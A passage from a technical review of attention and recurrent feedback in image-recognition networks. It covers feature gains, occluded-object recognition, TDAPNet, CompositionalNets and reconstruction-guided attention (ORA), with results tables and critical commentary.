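The equal split also makes false alarms seem less of a problem than they would be in a real search. If only one photograph in 100 showed a cat, even method B would produce about 19 false alarms for every cat it found.

Luo and colleagues also compared the attention layer with retraining the network's final layer, a common way to adapt a network to a new task. The final layer has 4,096,000 weights, but the 512 attention weights gave higher sensitivity on all three image sets at an $\alpha$ of 0.5. They suggest that the final layer comes too late in the network to change how it represents the image. The attention layer may also have done better because it has fewer weights and so is less likely to overfit.

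### Early or late layers

The attention layer had only one position in these experiments. Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, had already tried all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. They took their gains from a theory of attention in the brain, which holds that attending to something strengthens the neurons that prefer it and weakens the others. For each feature map and category they calculated a tuning value $f$, the map's average response to the category minus its average response to all categories, divided by the standard deviation. With $b$ for the map's ordinary response,

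$$h = (1 + \beta f)\, b$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of attention. At a $\beta$ of 0.75, a map with an $f$ of 0.4 becomes 30% stronger and one with an $f$ of −0.4 becomes 30% weaker.

Lindsay and Miller replaced the 1,000-class output with yes-or-no classifiers for 20 categories. They trained these on ordinary photographs and tested them on two photographs laid over each other or four in a grid. Without attention, the classifiers were correct 64.4% of the time on the overlaid photographs and 55.6% on the grids, when guessing would give 50%. Gains at the last convolutional layer added 18.8 and 22.8 percentage points, respectively. Gains at early layers added much less, and applying them at all layers together did no better than at a single layer. These results use the best $\beta$ for each category and layer, so they somewhat overstate the benefit.

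Gains applied in early layers had less effect because the maps that respond most strongly to a category are not necessarily the ones that help to recognise it. A map might respond strongly to the fur of cats, for example, while later layers use fur mainly as evidence for dogs. Lindsay and Miller used backpropagation to calculate how changing each map would affect the classification. The correlation between these gradients and the tuning values was about 0.2 in the early layers and rose to about 0.5 in the late ones. They also found that strengthening the maps tuned to a target in one layer did not reliably strengthen the maps tuned to it in the next, so the effect faded. Attention applied in an early layer could even counteract attention applied in a later one.

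Gains based on the gradients did significantly better than gains based on tuning in the middle layers, but the late layers were still the best place to apply them, so tuning was only part of the problem.

Gains learned through training can work well in early layers too. Rosenfeld, Biparva and Tsotsos (2017), in *Priming Neural Networks*, froze a network that locates and labels objects and trained a small add-on to convert the name of a class into a gain for each map. On photographs with only one class of object, the detector had a mean average precision, a standard score for detection, of 81.4%. Discarding detections of all other classes raised it to 85.2%. Gains in the first part of the detector, which has 15 convolutional layers, raised it to 87.1%, and gains in the very first layer already improved the score. Gains in later parts helped less.

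*Understanding the Effect of Visual Attention in CNNs* (Puhan and Priya, 2026) suggests why training may succeed at early stages where a calculated gradient does not. It studied two methods that reweight features according to the image, with no target, and used gradients to predict how the reweighting would change the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. The predictions were almost perfect at the last of four stages, with a correlation of 1.00, but at the first stage the correlations were −0.16 and −0.04. A gradient describes only small changes, and a large change at an early stage alters which units are active in every later stage. Training can adjust the gains in many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each. Reweighting at the first stage can still be useful, since one of the two methods was most accurate there, at 77.99% against 76.88% without attention.

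In *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, a study of hearing, Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2025) trained a network to report a word spoken by one voice in a mixture after receiving a sample of that voice. Versions with gains at only the first or the last stage tended to do worse than the version with gains throughout. Even with gains throughout, the target voice stood out from the others only at later stages. The stages where attention acts can therefore differ from those where its effect becomes visible.

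### Noise and blur

Rosenfeld and colleagues also added random noise to the test photographs, although neither the detector nor the gains had been trained with noise. At a fairly high noise level, the gains gave a score of 34.8%, compared with 24.1% for discarding the other classes. Both methods use the name of the class, which is itself valuable information, so the difference of 10.7 points is what the gains add beyond that information.

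Some of that benefit might disappear if the network trained on noisy images. Thorat, van Gerven and Peelen (2019), in *The functional role of cue-driven feature-based feedback in object recognition*, tested this with blurred pictures of clothes and a small, fully connected network. They subtracted the false alarm rate from the hit rate to get a score, and compared the effect of cueing the network with a garment's name to that of an uninformative cue. The name raised the score by 21.4 points at the heaviest blur when the network had trained only on single, sharp items, but by just 2.3 points when it had trained on blurred and crowded pictures. Attention to a target may therefore help most with kinds of image damage that the network did not see in training.

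### Ten guesses about a damaged digit

Wang, Song and colleagues (2014), in *Attentional Neural Network*, use a target class even when nobody knows what the image shows. Their network, which is not convolutional, tries each of the ten digits as a hypothesis and keeps the one that works best. For an image $x$ and a hypothesis $b$, such as "this is a 2", it computes

$$h = \sigma(Wx) \odot \sigma(Ub) \qquad\quad y = \sigma(W'h) \qquad\quad x' = (y > \tau) \odot x$$

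where $\sigma$ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1. The matrix $W$ extracts features from the image, and $U$ converts the hypothesis into a gate for each feature. From the features that remain, $W'$ reconstructs a cleaned-up digit $y$. The network then returns to the original image and keeps only the pixels where $y$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. An ordinary classifier, trained on clean digits, labels the result. If its label matches the hypothesis, the hypothesis becomes a candidate, and the candidate with the most confident label wins.

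Wang and colleagues trained $W$ on noisy digits, then fixed it and trained $U$ to reproduce the clean digit from the noisy one. On digits with random noise in the background, the network had an error rate of 3.22%, compared with 4.48% for the best earlier method in their comparison. On digits with pieces of photographs in the background, its error rate was 15.33%, worse than the best earlier method's 12.25%. The version trained on random noise transferred poorly to the photographic backgrounds, where its error rate was 22.30%.

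They also laid two digits over each other. With five rounds of filtering, the network identified at least one of the digits in 95.46% of 5,000 pairs and both in 44.62%. With a single round, it found both in only 36.28%. Background noise reduced the five-round figures only slightly, to 93.72% and 41.66%. A general noise filter would not be enough for this task, because each digit is clutter for the other, and which strokes to remove depends on which digit the network is looking for.

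### When the hypothesis is wrong

A wrong hypothesis can lead the network to construct evidence for it. When Wang and colleagues gave their network the wrong digit, it selected the strokes that digit shared with the real one and assembled the missing strokes from the background. In one pair, a 1 and a 5 together looked like a perfect 8, and the network extracted a convincing digit for each of five different hypotheses. Repetition made this worse on noisy backgrounds, because confidence in both right and wrong hypotheses tended to rise with every round.

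Their main safeguard is returning to the original image. The reconstruction can remove pixels but cannot add any, so a false digit has to be formed from what is already in the image, though bright, busy backgrounds often contain enough to form one. A second safeguard is competition among the hypotheses, with each confidence score adjusted for the classifier's usual confidence in that digit. For noisy backgrounds, they also stopped after one round. Later networks rely more heavily on checking a hypothesis by reconstruction.

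Trying every hypothesis is practical with ten digits but takes much more computation with 1,000 classes. Wang and colleagues propose a first pass with the hypothesis "some digit" to produce a shortlist. This saves time, but if the damage keeps the correct class off the shortlist, the later passes can only choose among wrong answers.

Luo and colleagues include no mechanism to reject a wrong target, but they measure the false alarms and limit them by choosing a moderate $\alpha$. Lindsay and Miller also tested on images without the target, and checked whether attention did more than lower the threshold. For the same rise in false alarms, applying gains at the last convolutional layer produced more hits than lowering the final classifier's threshold. In a separate test with striped patterns, attention to a feature mainly made the network more likely to output "yes", while attention to a location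 improved sensitivity more. Rosenfeld and colleagues named only classes that were in the photograph, so their scores don't measure the effect of naming a wrong one.

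## Recognising objects behind occluders

A network must recognise a partly hidden object from the visible part, or fill in the rest, without mistaking the occluder's edges for the object's own. Strengthening or weakening features cannot restore the hidden part. Researchers have tested whether feedback helps, using artificial images of digits and clothes as well as photographs of vehicles.

### Digits under debris and behind other digits

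*Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* (Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte, 2017) tests every workable combination of bottom-up, lateral and top-down connections on images of digits. The digits all have the same font and size, so only position and occlusion vary. In the debris task, 10, 30 or 50 fragments of digits lie on top of a single target digit. In the clutter task, three, four or five whole digits overlap and the network must name them all. A network can handle debris by suppressing whatever lies in front of the target, but this doesn't work for clutter because the digits in front are also targets.

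Each network has two convolutional layers and an output layer. The letters in its name stand for its connections: B for bottom-up, L for lateral and T for top-down. The top-down connection runs from the second layer to the first. Networks with loops run for four time steps, and the last step determines the label.

Loops add weights, so Spoerer and colleagues also trained two enlarged feedforward networks. B-F has twice as many filters in each layer, and B-K has filters five pixels wide instead of three. The table shows the percentage of digits that each network got wrong.

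| Network | Weights | Moderate debris | Heavy debris | 3 digits | 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9,898 | 40.73% | 75.63% | 9.35% | 19.57% |
| B-F | 38,218 | 31.16% | 68.49% | 6.30% | 16.50% |
| B-K | 26,794 | 11.68% | 29.58% | 3.74% | 13.97% |
| BT | 19,114 | 7.31% | 17.01% | 3.97% | 15.80% |
| BL | 28,330 | 3.72% | 11.13% | 2.45% | 12.31% |
| BLT | 37,546 | 3.70% | 9.32% | 1.85% | 11.50% |

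On debris, every recurrent network beat all three feedforward networks. B-K had learned the digits themselves well, so its difficulty was with the occlusion. After training on heavy debris, it misread only 0.34% of uncovered digits, fewer than any of the recurrent networks. The recurrent networks had a less clear advantage on clutter, where BT did worse than B-K with four or five digits.

Comparing BL with BLT shows what top-down connections add to lateral ones. They made no significant difference under light or moderate debris, but lowered the error by 1.8 percentage points under heavy debris and by 0.6 to 0.8 in clutter. However, BLT also has 9,216 more weights than BL, about a third more, and the study includes no BL enlarged to match it. Spoerer and colleagues argue that the number of weights can't be the whole explanation, because B-F has the most weights and did poorly. But B-F beat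 B on every task, so extra weights did help, and they could account for a gain of one or two points. Each network was also trained only once per task, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The loops also help by letting each unit respond to more of the image. Going by the layer sizes, a unit in the second layer of B depends on a patch 8 pixels wide in a 32-by-32 image. The patch is 14 pixels wide in B-K, and in BL it grows to 20 by the fourth step. A wider patch makes it easier to distinguish a digit from a fragment, but larger filters or more layers can widen it without a loop.

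The better evidence for top-down connections comes from a test with noise instead of occlusion. When the noise on handwritten digits was twice as strong as the signal, BL misclassified 11.51% of them, BLT 8.85% and BT 8.69%. BT has fewer weights than BL, so size can't explain its lower error rate. Averaging out the noise over time can't explain it either, because the noise is the same at every step. With half as much noise, the three networks' error rates were within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

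### Discounting the occluder

*Recurrent Connections Aid Occluded Object Recognition by Discounting Occluders* (Ernst, Triesch and Burwick, 2019) places the digits in a simple three-dimensional scene, with the target at the back and two to four other digits at different distances in front of it. The network receives either one image or a pair showing the scene as two eyes would see it. With four occluders and a single image, the error rate was 45.5% for BLT, 46.3% for BL, 47.7% for BT, and between 51.2% and 54.6% for the feedforward networks.

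Ernst and colleagues compared the last hidden layer's activity for an occluded digit with its activity for the target alone and for the occluder alone. Over the four steps, the activity for the occluded digit moved closer to the target's, relative to the occluder's. The lateral and top-down weights also became slightly negative on average during training, which would fit with suppression. They concluded that the loops "discount" the occluder. However, training rewards the correct label at every step, and the activity would probably drift towards the target's in any network that improves from step to step, whether or not it treats the occluder separately.

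*Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis* (2021), a later study by the same three researchers, gives more direct evidence. They used handwritten digits, clothes and 79 rendered household objects, and mapped how much each part of a digit image contributed to BLT's label. The average contribution of a target pixel rose from 0.112% of the total at the first step to 0.209% at the fourth. By then an occluder pixel contributed 0.093%, hardly more than a background pixel at 0.090%.

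This study also included a stronger feedforward control, B-D, which has four layers instead of two and the same number of weights as BL. The table shows error rates for single images.

| Network | Handwritten digits, random position | Household objects, centred |
|---|---|---|
| B-K | 42.9% | 28.4% |
| B-D | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| BT | 31.5% | 25.2% |
| BL | 25.2% | 22.4% |
| BLT | 24.5% | 21.2% |

The looped networks clearly performed best on the digits, but the deeper feedforward network (B-D) performed best on the household objects, the most realistic images in the study. Ernst and colleagues suspect that B-D benefited from the objects' fixed central position, which leaves the same parts of the target visible in most images. Consistent with this, B-D also did best on the digits when they were centred. The household objects were always centred, so the study does not test whether the looped networks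 would do better on them in other positions.

Adding top-down connections to lateral ones again helped little. Across the ten combinations of images and viewing conditions, BLT's error was at most 1.2 points lower than BL's, and in three of them it was slightly higher.

### Explaining away

A network can discount an occluder's features more easily if it recognises the occluder. Those features should then stop counting as evidence about the hidden object. This is called explaining away, a term from probability theory. When one cause is enough to account for an observation, there is less reason to believe in another.

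Suppose a hidden item of clothing is equally likely to be a pullover or a boot. A long straight edge is visible, and such edges appear in 60% of pullovers but only 20% of boots, so the edge favours "pullover" by three to one. If the network then recognises that the edge belongs to a bag in front, the odds return to even, because the edge would be there whatever the hidden item was. The bag can also explain why a feature is missing. If it covers the place where a heel would be, the absence of a heel no longer counts against "boot".

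*Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* (Kang, Midler and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 23 network designs. Each image showed two items of clothing, one covering 50% to 75% of the other. Some networks had to name only the hidden item. Others had to name both, and most of the recurrent ones named the front item at one time step and the hidden item at the next.

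Almost all the looped networks recognised the hidden item better if they had to name the one in front first. Feedforward networks, which named both at once, did slightly worse on the hidden item than when they had to name only that item. The benefit doesn't seem to come simply from having a second task, because naming the hidden item first did not help with the item in front, which is fully visible and has nothing in front of it to explain away.

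Kang and colleagues then replaced the networks' internal activity after the first step with activity from another image that had the same hidden item but a different occluder. The networks became much worse at naming the hidden item, especially when the replaced activity was in the lower layers. The equivalent experiment for the occluder made little difference. The networks were therefore using information about the occluder from the first step to interpret the image at the second.

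However, this does not require a loop. Kang and colleagues also built feedforward networks that identified the item in front at one layer and the hidden item at a later layer. These recognised the hidden item better than networks that identified the two in reverse order. The benefit comes from having information about the occluder before the network identifies the hidden object. A loop is a convenient way to arrange this, but extra layers also work.

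The experiments also provide little evidence about top-down feedback. The main looped networks had only lateral recurrence. Kang and colleagues tried many patterns of top-down connections, but found many of them hard to train and reported only the four that performed competitively. All the networks that named both items also learned from labels for the occluder, which ordinary photograph collections lack.

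Recurrence also had no general advantage under occlusion. A feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers did nearly as well as the best looped network, which ran for ten steps. Accuracy depended much more on the number of successive processing stages (layers or time steps) than on the number of weights. *Beyond core object recognition* had earlier reported that a network with local recurrence matched people on occluded objects, while a conventional feedforward network did much worse. A deeper feedforward network might have narrowed that gap.

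People, too, seem to benefit from seeing the occluder first. In an online experiment, 41 participants named the hidden item correctly in 76.5% of trials after a preview of the item in front, and in 72.5% after a preview of a random item. This is consistent with explaining away, though the preview may also have helped by showing them which of the two items not to report.

### TDAPNet

*TDAPNet* (Xiao, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2019) uses top-down feedback to recognise partly hidden vehicles in photographs. The network is designed to train on uncovered objects and still recognise covered ones, since no training set can include every possible occluder. It keeps the convolutional layers of VGG-16 but replaces the usual classifier with a comparison to stored examples.

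These examples are called prototypes. Each class has four, and each prototype is a complete set of feature maps from the fifth pooling layer. They start as averages of clusters of training images, and training then adjusts them. The four prototypes of a class mostly represent different viewpoints, such as a car from the front and from the side. In the simplest version, the network gives a new image the class of the nearest prototype.

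An occluder disturbs this comparison, because it changes the features wherever it appears. TDAPNet therefore estimates which positions show a familiar part. It keeps a dictionary of 512 feature patterns that occur often in the training images, many of which correspond to parts such as wheels. At each position $i$ in the fourth pooling layer, it compares the features $f_i$ with every pattern $d_k$ and keeps the best match:

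$$a_i = \max\big(0,\ \max_k f_i\cdot d_k\big) \qquad\quad A_i = \frac{\min(\max(a_i, a_l),\ a_u)}{a_u}$$

The result is an attention map with values between 0 and 1. The limits $a_l$ and $a_u$ vary with the image so that about a fifth of the positions receive full weight and the weakest fifth share one low weight. If $a_u$ is 10 and $a_l$ is 2, for example, matches of 12, 5 and 1 become weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. No weight drops to zero, so the network can recover if it wrongly treats part of the object as an occluder.

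TDAPNet first uses this map for partial matching. With $f$ now standing for the features in the fifth pooling layer and $p$ for a prototype, the distance between them is

$$d(f, p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f\odot A - p\odot A\rVert^2$$

so a mismatch counts for little at a position with a low weight. This step involves no feedback.

The filters combine neighbouring positions, so an occluder also distorts the features of visible parts next to it. TDAPNet uses feedback to reduce this distortion. It enlarges the attention map to fit the first pooling layer, multiplies the features there by the map and runs the later layers again. This weakens the occluder's features, so they should distort their surroundings less. The network then calculates a new attention map from the result and can repeat the process. The feedback modulates gain by location, which dasNet could not do. The signal depends only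 on whether a position resembles some familiar part, not on a guess about the class.

### What the feedback added

The Occluded-Vehicles benchmark uses photographs from PASCAL3D+. The four types of occluder are white boxes, noise boxes, textured boxes and cut-out objects. They hide 20–40%, 40–60% or 60–80% of the vehicle. The table below shows the average accuracy over the four types at each of these three levels, and the last column shows the average over all 13 test conditions.

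| Network | Uncovered | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.4% | 96.1% | 86.4% | 58.6% | 81.8% |
| Prototypes only | 99.2% | 96.8% | 89.2% | 60.6% | 83.5% |
| Prototypes and partial matching | 99.3% | 98.3% | 94.7% | 81.4% | 92.1% |
| TDAPNet, three rounds of feedback | 99.3% | 98.3% | 95.5% | 83.2% | 92.8% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.3% | 99.5% |

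TDAPNet was 11 points more accurate than VGG-16 overall, but only 0.7 of those points came from the feedback. Most of the rest came from partial matching. The feedback helped most when cut-out objects hid 60–80% of the vehicle, where it raised accuracy from 74.5% to 79.8%. When white boxes hid the same share, it lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 82.1%. A fourth round of feedback brought no further improvement.

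On handwritten digits behind boxes, the feedback mattered more. VGG-16 averaged 52.1%, prototypes with partial matching 64.9%, and TDAPNet 69.3% after four rounds.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether feedback reduced the occluder's distortion of the features, as intended. They measured the difference between the features of an occluded photograph and those of the same photograph without the occluder. Four rounds of feedback reduced this difference by 10% to 22%, depending on the occluder. But the attention map multiplies features by 1 or less, so it shrinks the features of both photographs and the difference between them. Some of the reduction would therefore occur even if the distortion stayed the same relative to the size of the features.

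### A network that improved on the first pass

The feedback in TDAPNet follows a fixed formula. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, let training determine what the feedback does. They added three top-down loops to VGG-16, each from the end of one block to the end of the block before it, along with lateral connections. With $b$ for the forward signal, $l$ for the lateral signal and $z$ for the top-down one, a layer with feedback computes

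$$h(t) = b(t) + \tanh\big(W * [\,l(t-1),\, z(t-1)\,]\big)$$

The tanh function limits the correction to between −1 and 1, so the feedback can raise or lower a response. Yan and colleagues also tried multiplying by the feedback, but this worked less well in their network.

The network was trained on ImageNet with four rounds of feedback, then tested on noisy ImageNet photographs and on vehicles behind irrelevant objects. On the first pass, before the feedback takes effect, the network has the same structure as VGG-16.

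| Test | VGG-16 | Looped network, first pass | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 71.1% | 71.6% | 71.7% |
| Moderate noise (30%) | 39.0% | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Heavy noise (50%) | 13.0% | 18.0% | 18.2% |
| Occluded vehicles | 34.5% | 50.0% | 50.7% |

About 96% of the improvement on occluded vehicles was already present on the first pass, before any feedback, and the same was true under heavy noise. Training with feedback loops had changed the forward filters, and these changes produced most of the improvement. A single round of feedback during training was enough for most of the improvement under noise.

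To find the reason, Yan and colleagues examined clusters of features that correspond to parts of objects, such as eyes. The clusters were about equally useful for classification in both networks. But when noise covered a patch of the image, the looped network was more likely to assign the patch to the same cluster as before. They suggest that feedback during training carries information to the early layers about which features matter, and that the filters then learn to detect those features in poor conditions.

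It is less clear that top-down feedback was responsible. Yan and colleagues also trained networks with only one type of connection and tested them under heavy noise:

| Connections during training | First pass | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None (VGG-16) | 13.0% | – |
| Lateral only | 15.1% | 16.0% |
| Top-down only | 11.3% | 16.1% |
| Both | 18.0% | 18.2% |

With top-down connections alone, the network did worse than VGG-16 on the first pass and overtook it only when feedback was running. The improved first pass therefore depended on lateral connections, although adding top-down connections improved it further. This comparison covers noise but not occlusion, where the overall gain was largest.

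Yan and colleagues describe their baseline only as the standard VGG-16, so additional training may account for some of the difference. The baseline also scored only 34.5% on occluded vehicles, which left more room for improvement. In the TDAPNet study, a VGG-16 trained on unoccluded vehicles from the same benchmark reached 52.2% even when cut-out objects hid 60–80% of each vehicle.

### Modelling the occluder without a loop

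*Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CompositionalNets, which account for the occluder explicitly and need only one forward pass. Like TDAPNet, they replace the usual classifier with a description of each class from several viewpoints. For a car seen from the side, this description gives the likely features at each position, such as those of a wheel near the bottom. CompositionalNets also learn five occluder models from photographs that contain none of the target objects. These models describe the features of, for example, plain or textured surfaces.

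At every position, the object model and the occluder models compete to explain the features. Let $E_{i,y}^m$ be the log-likelihood of the features at position $i$ for class $y$ and viewpoint $m$, and $O_i$ their log-likelihood under the best occluder model. The score for the class is then

$$s_y = \max_m \sum_i \max\big(E_{i,y}^m,\ O_i\big)$$

Suppose leaves cover a car's wheel. The car model gives the features there a log-likelihood of −9 and the occluder model gives them −4, so the position contributes the higher value, −4, to the score for "car". If the bus model fits the leaves just as badly, the position contributes −4 to "bus" too, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. This is a form of explaining away, although the network doesn't have to classify the occluder as a bush.

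Kortylewski and colleagues also collected photographs with real occlusion from MS-COCO, a large set of everyday scenes, because pasted boxes and cut-outs may not be representative. They tested networks trained only on uncovered vehicles, then retrained them with artificial occluders pasted onto the training images. An earlier paper on the method, also called *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), includes a version that combines two layers of VGG-16. The table gives average accuracy over all levels of occlusion, including none.

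| Network | Artificial occlusion | Real occlusion | Real occlusion, trained with pasted occluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 83.6% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| ResNeXt | 83.4% | 88.5% | 94.1% |
| TDAPNet | 92.8% | 86.5% | 89.3% |
| CompositionalNet, VGG-16 | 95.4% | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| CompositionalNet, ResNeXt | 94.1% | 94.8% | 95.0% |

TDAPNet's advantage shrank on real occlusion. It still outperformed VGG-16, on which it is based, but did worse than ResNeXt, a newer feedforward network not specifically designed to handle occlusion. VGG-16 also outperformed TDAPNet when trained on images with pasted occluders. CompositionalNets did better than both, although they used no feedback and had little need for occluded training images.

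Training on occluded images also brought the ordinary ResNeXt to within a point of its compositional version. At the heaviest level of real occlusion, they scored 89.0% and 91.8%, a difference of only two photographs out of 73.

CompositionalNets do less well with more classes. On 100 classes from ImageNet, with 60–80% of each object hidden, a CompositionalNet recognised 16.0% of the objects, while a ResNeXt trained on images with random squares masked out recognised 10.5%. On unoccluded objects, the CompositionalNet was slightly less accurate than the ResNeXt, at 94.2% against 97.1%.

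### Recent tests on the same photographs

The two-layer CompositionalNet has the highest of these classification scores on Occluded-Vehicles, at 95.4%. More recent studies have used a related benchmark, Occluded PASCAL3D+, for other tasks. It covers all 12 object types in PASCAL3D+, and *Neural Textured Deformable Meshes for Robust Analysis-by-Synthesis* (2023) describes its occluders as objects taken from MS-COCO.

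*PASR* (2026) describes a system that finds the 3D model matching a photographed object. For cars, its performance fell by 5.14% between no occlusion and the heaviest occlusion, while that of two earlier methods fell by 26.6% and 34.14%. Light occlusion improved one method's results for aeroplanes, possibly because the occluders hid distracting parts of the background.

Estimating which way an object faces is harder when much of it is hidden. In *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026), a new model was correct to within 30 degrees for 79.8% of unoccluded objects and 63.0% at the heaviest level of occlusion. A competing model, OriAny.V2, reached 70.6% at that level, though its training data overlapped with the benchmark. In another test, which hid part of each object behind a single black rectangle, the new model's accuracy fell only to 74.8% when the rectangle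 filled 40% of the object's bounding box, but to 44.0% at 70% and 20.4% at 80%.

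## Attending to what the network can reconstruct

In the digit network of Wang and colleagues, a wrong hypothesis could produce a convincing digit because a classifier judged only the cleaned-up result. A safer method is to compare the result with the original image. *The attentive reconstruction of objects facilitates robust object recognition* (Ahn, Adeli and Zelinsky, 2024) describes a network that does this, called ORA (Object Reconstruction-guided Attention). ORA reconstructs the object that best fits its current features, measures how much the reconstruction differs from the image, and uses the best reconstruction to select what it processes on the next pass. Predictive coding networks also generate predictions, but they use them to correct each layer's activity.

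### One cycle

ORA's encoder is an ordinary convolutional network with either two layers or 18. Its output goes into a few hundred or more feature slots of eight numbers each, and from there into ten object slots, one for each digit. An object slot has 16 numbers, so it can record what the digit looks like, such as its size or the thickness of its strokes, as well as whether it is present. If $v$ is the total input to a slot, the slot contains

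$$o = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{1+\lVert v\rVert^2}\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

This keeps the direction of $v$ but squeezes its length to between 0 and 1. The length is the score for that digit. A decoder with three fully connected layers turns the 16 numbers back into a picture.

ORA trains only on clean digits, with two losses. The first pushes the length of the correct slot towards 1 and the lengths of the other slots towards 0. The second penalises differences between the decoder's drawing and the image. The decoder therefore learns to draw clean digits and is never trained to draw noise. The feedback runs only after training, when the network classifies new images.

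After the first forward pass, ORA draws a version of each of the ten digits and calculates the mean squared error of each drawing. It then adjusts the connections between features and digits. The connection from feature $i$ to digit $j$ is multiplied by

$$c_{ij} = b_{ij}\, r_j$$

where $b_{ij}$ is higher when the feature agrees with the slot's content, and $r_j$ is higher when the drawing has a smaller error. ORA rescales both across the ten digits so that the highest value is 1, and raises anything below 0.5 to 0.5. A connection can therefore lose up to three quarters of its strength but never disappears. ORA repeats this adjustment three times per pass. This is its feature attention.

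Spatial attention masks the input to the next pass wherever the drawing of the highest-scoring digit is darker than 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). ORA then rescales the brightness of what remains and runs the encoder again. It stops when the probabilities are concentrated enough on one digit, or after five passes.

The paper is inconsistent about the input to the next pass. The main text describes the mask as a filter on the incoming image, but in the methods section the mask multiplies ORA's own drawing. In the second case, the encoder would receive the drawing instead of the image, and later passes could more easily reinforce an early mistake.

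### Choosing between a 3 and a 5

A 3 and a 5 differ mainly in the upper half, where the stroke is on the right in a 3 and on the left in a 5. In this invented example, four brightness values stand for a whole image of a 3, with some noise at the upper left.

| | Top bar | Upper left | Upper right | Lower curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | – |
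| Drawing of a 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Drawing of a 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.22 |

Suppose "5" scores 0.6 on the first pass and "3" scores 0.5, but the drawing of "3" is better. With only two candidates, the better drawing gets a factor of 1 and the worse one 0.5. Multiplying the scores by these factors gives 0.5 for "3" and 0.3 for "5", so "3" now ranks first. The mask from its drawing then removes the noise at the upper left, and the next pass receives a cleaner 3.

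Accounting for the reconstruction error doesn't always correct a wrong first guess. If the first scores had been 0.9 for "5" and 0.4 for "3", the adjusted scores would be 0.45 and 0.4, so "5" would still score higher. The mask would then keep the noise and remove the real stroke at the upper right, making the image look more like a 5 than before.

### Results on damaged digits

Ahn and colleagues tested ORA on MNIST-C without training it on any of the corruptions. They also report an average for eight corruptions that change local detail but keep the digit's overall shape: two kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, fog, splatter, dotted lines and zigzags. The first five rows of the table give their networks' results, averaged over five training runs. The other rows come from Mu and Gilmer, whose published averages include the uncorrupted digits. Those averages were recalculated for the table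 to exclude the uncorrupted digits.

| Network | All 15 corruptions | Eight shape corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ORA, 18-layer encoder | 91.8% | 96.2% |
| ORA, 2-layer encoder | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| Feedforward, 2 layers | 88.9% | 91.8% |
| Feedforward, 18 layers | 81.9% | 86.4% |
| CapsNet | 75.1% | 81.9% |
| Benchmark study: plain feedforward | 90.7% | 95.1% |
| Benchmark study: three adversarially trained networks | 77.5–80.0% | 81.4–83.5% |
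| Benchmark study: ABS | 81.4% | 88.7% |

ORA was 2.9 percentage points more accurate than the better of its two feedforward baselines across all the corruptions, and 4.4 points more accurate on the shape corruptions. Ahn and colleagues also compared it with the adversarially trained networks and ABS, but not with the plain feedforward network from the same benchmark study. ORA leads that network by only about one point on both measures. This lead is small, given that the standard deviation between ORA's training runs was about 0.7 points.

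Adversarially trained networks are also a weak baseline here, because adversarial training lowers accuracy on this benchmark. The comparison doesn't show how ORA would cope with an attack, since Ahn and colleagues did not test it on adversarial perturbations. CNN-F, another network with generative feedback, has been tested on them.

ORA's advantage over a feedforward network with the same encoder depended heavily on that encoder. With 18 layers, ORA was almost ten points more accurate, and the feedforward network overfitted. With two layers, ORA was slightly less accurate overall and only one point better on the shape corruptions.

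ORA's largest gain was under fog, where it needed more than two passes on average, compared with 1.4 for the shape corruptions. ABS, a generative model, did better than the plain network on zigzags (96.2% against 91.8%) but scored only 52.1% under fog. Fog may have reduced ORA's accuracy less because its mask can remove haze outside the digit. Rescaling brightness may also restore contrast lost to the fog. A feedforward network could rescale brightness too, so testing one that does would show how much of the gain requires reconstruction.

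Accuracy improved much less on the remaining seven corruptions, which shift, rotate, shear, resize or brighten the digit, invert a stripe through it, or reduce it to its edges. The averages imply that ORA is 86.8% accurate on these seven and its feedforward baseline is 85.7% accurate. ORA's decoder has learned to draw digits only at the positions and sizes in the training set, so it probably puts the mask in the wrong place when the digit has moved.

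A related network from the same laboratory addresses this by building the movements into the decoder. In *Using Generated Object Reconstructions to Study Object-based Attention*, Ahn, Adeli and Zelinsky gave the network a learned template for each type of object, which the decoder can rotate, resize and shift. They trained it without labels on single, centred digits. It scored 0.94 on transformed digits, compared with 0.90 for a feedforward ResNet-50 trained with labels. The advantage was larger when two digits overlapped heavily, at 0.73 against 0.42. But the feedforward network did better in a search for a particular digit among four blurred ones, at 0.94 against 0.90.

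### What the mask and the feature weights contribute

Ahn and colleagues tested each kind of attention separately by removing it from the version of ORA with the 18-layer encoder. Without the spatial mask, accuracy fell by more than six points. That would put ORA below the two-layer feedforward network, so most of its advantage depends on the mask and not just on training the network to reconstruct its input. The CapsNet result supports this. CapsNet also has object slots and learns to reconstruct its input, but it has no top-down attention, and it performed worst of all.

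Removing feature attention had no significant effect on accuracy, but ORA then needed more passes to reach a confident answer. With the two-layer encoder, feature attention also improved accuracy. A stronger encoder may already separate the digits well enough that the feature weights have little to correct.

The paper gives two incompatible figures for how often masking corrects a wrong first guess. One passage gives more than 90%, and another gives about 6%, with a maximum of 40% under fog. The 6% figure matches the six-point drop in accuracy if it is a share of all images, not of wrong first guesses. In that case, masking corrected somewhat less than half of the initial errors, since about 8% of images were still misclassified at the end.

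### Human reaction times and errors

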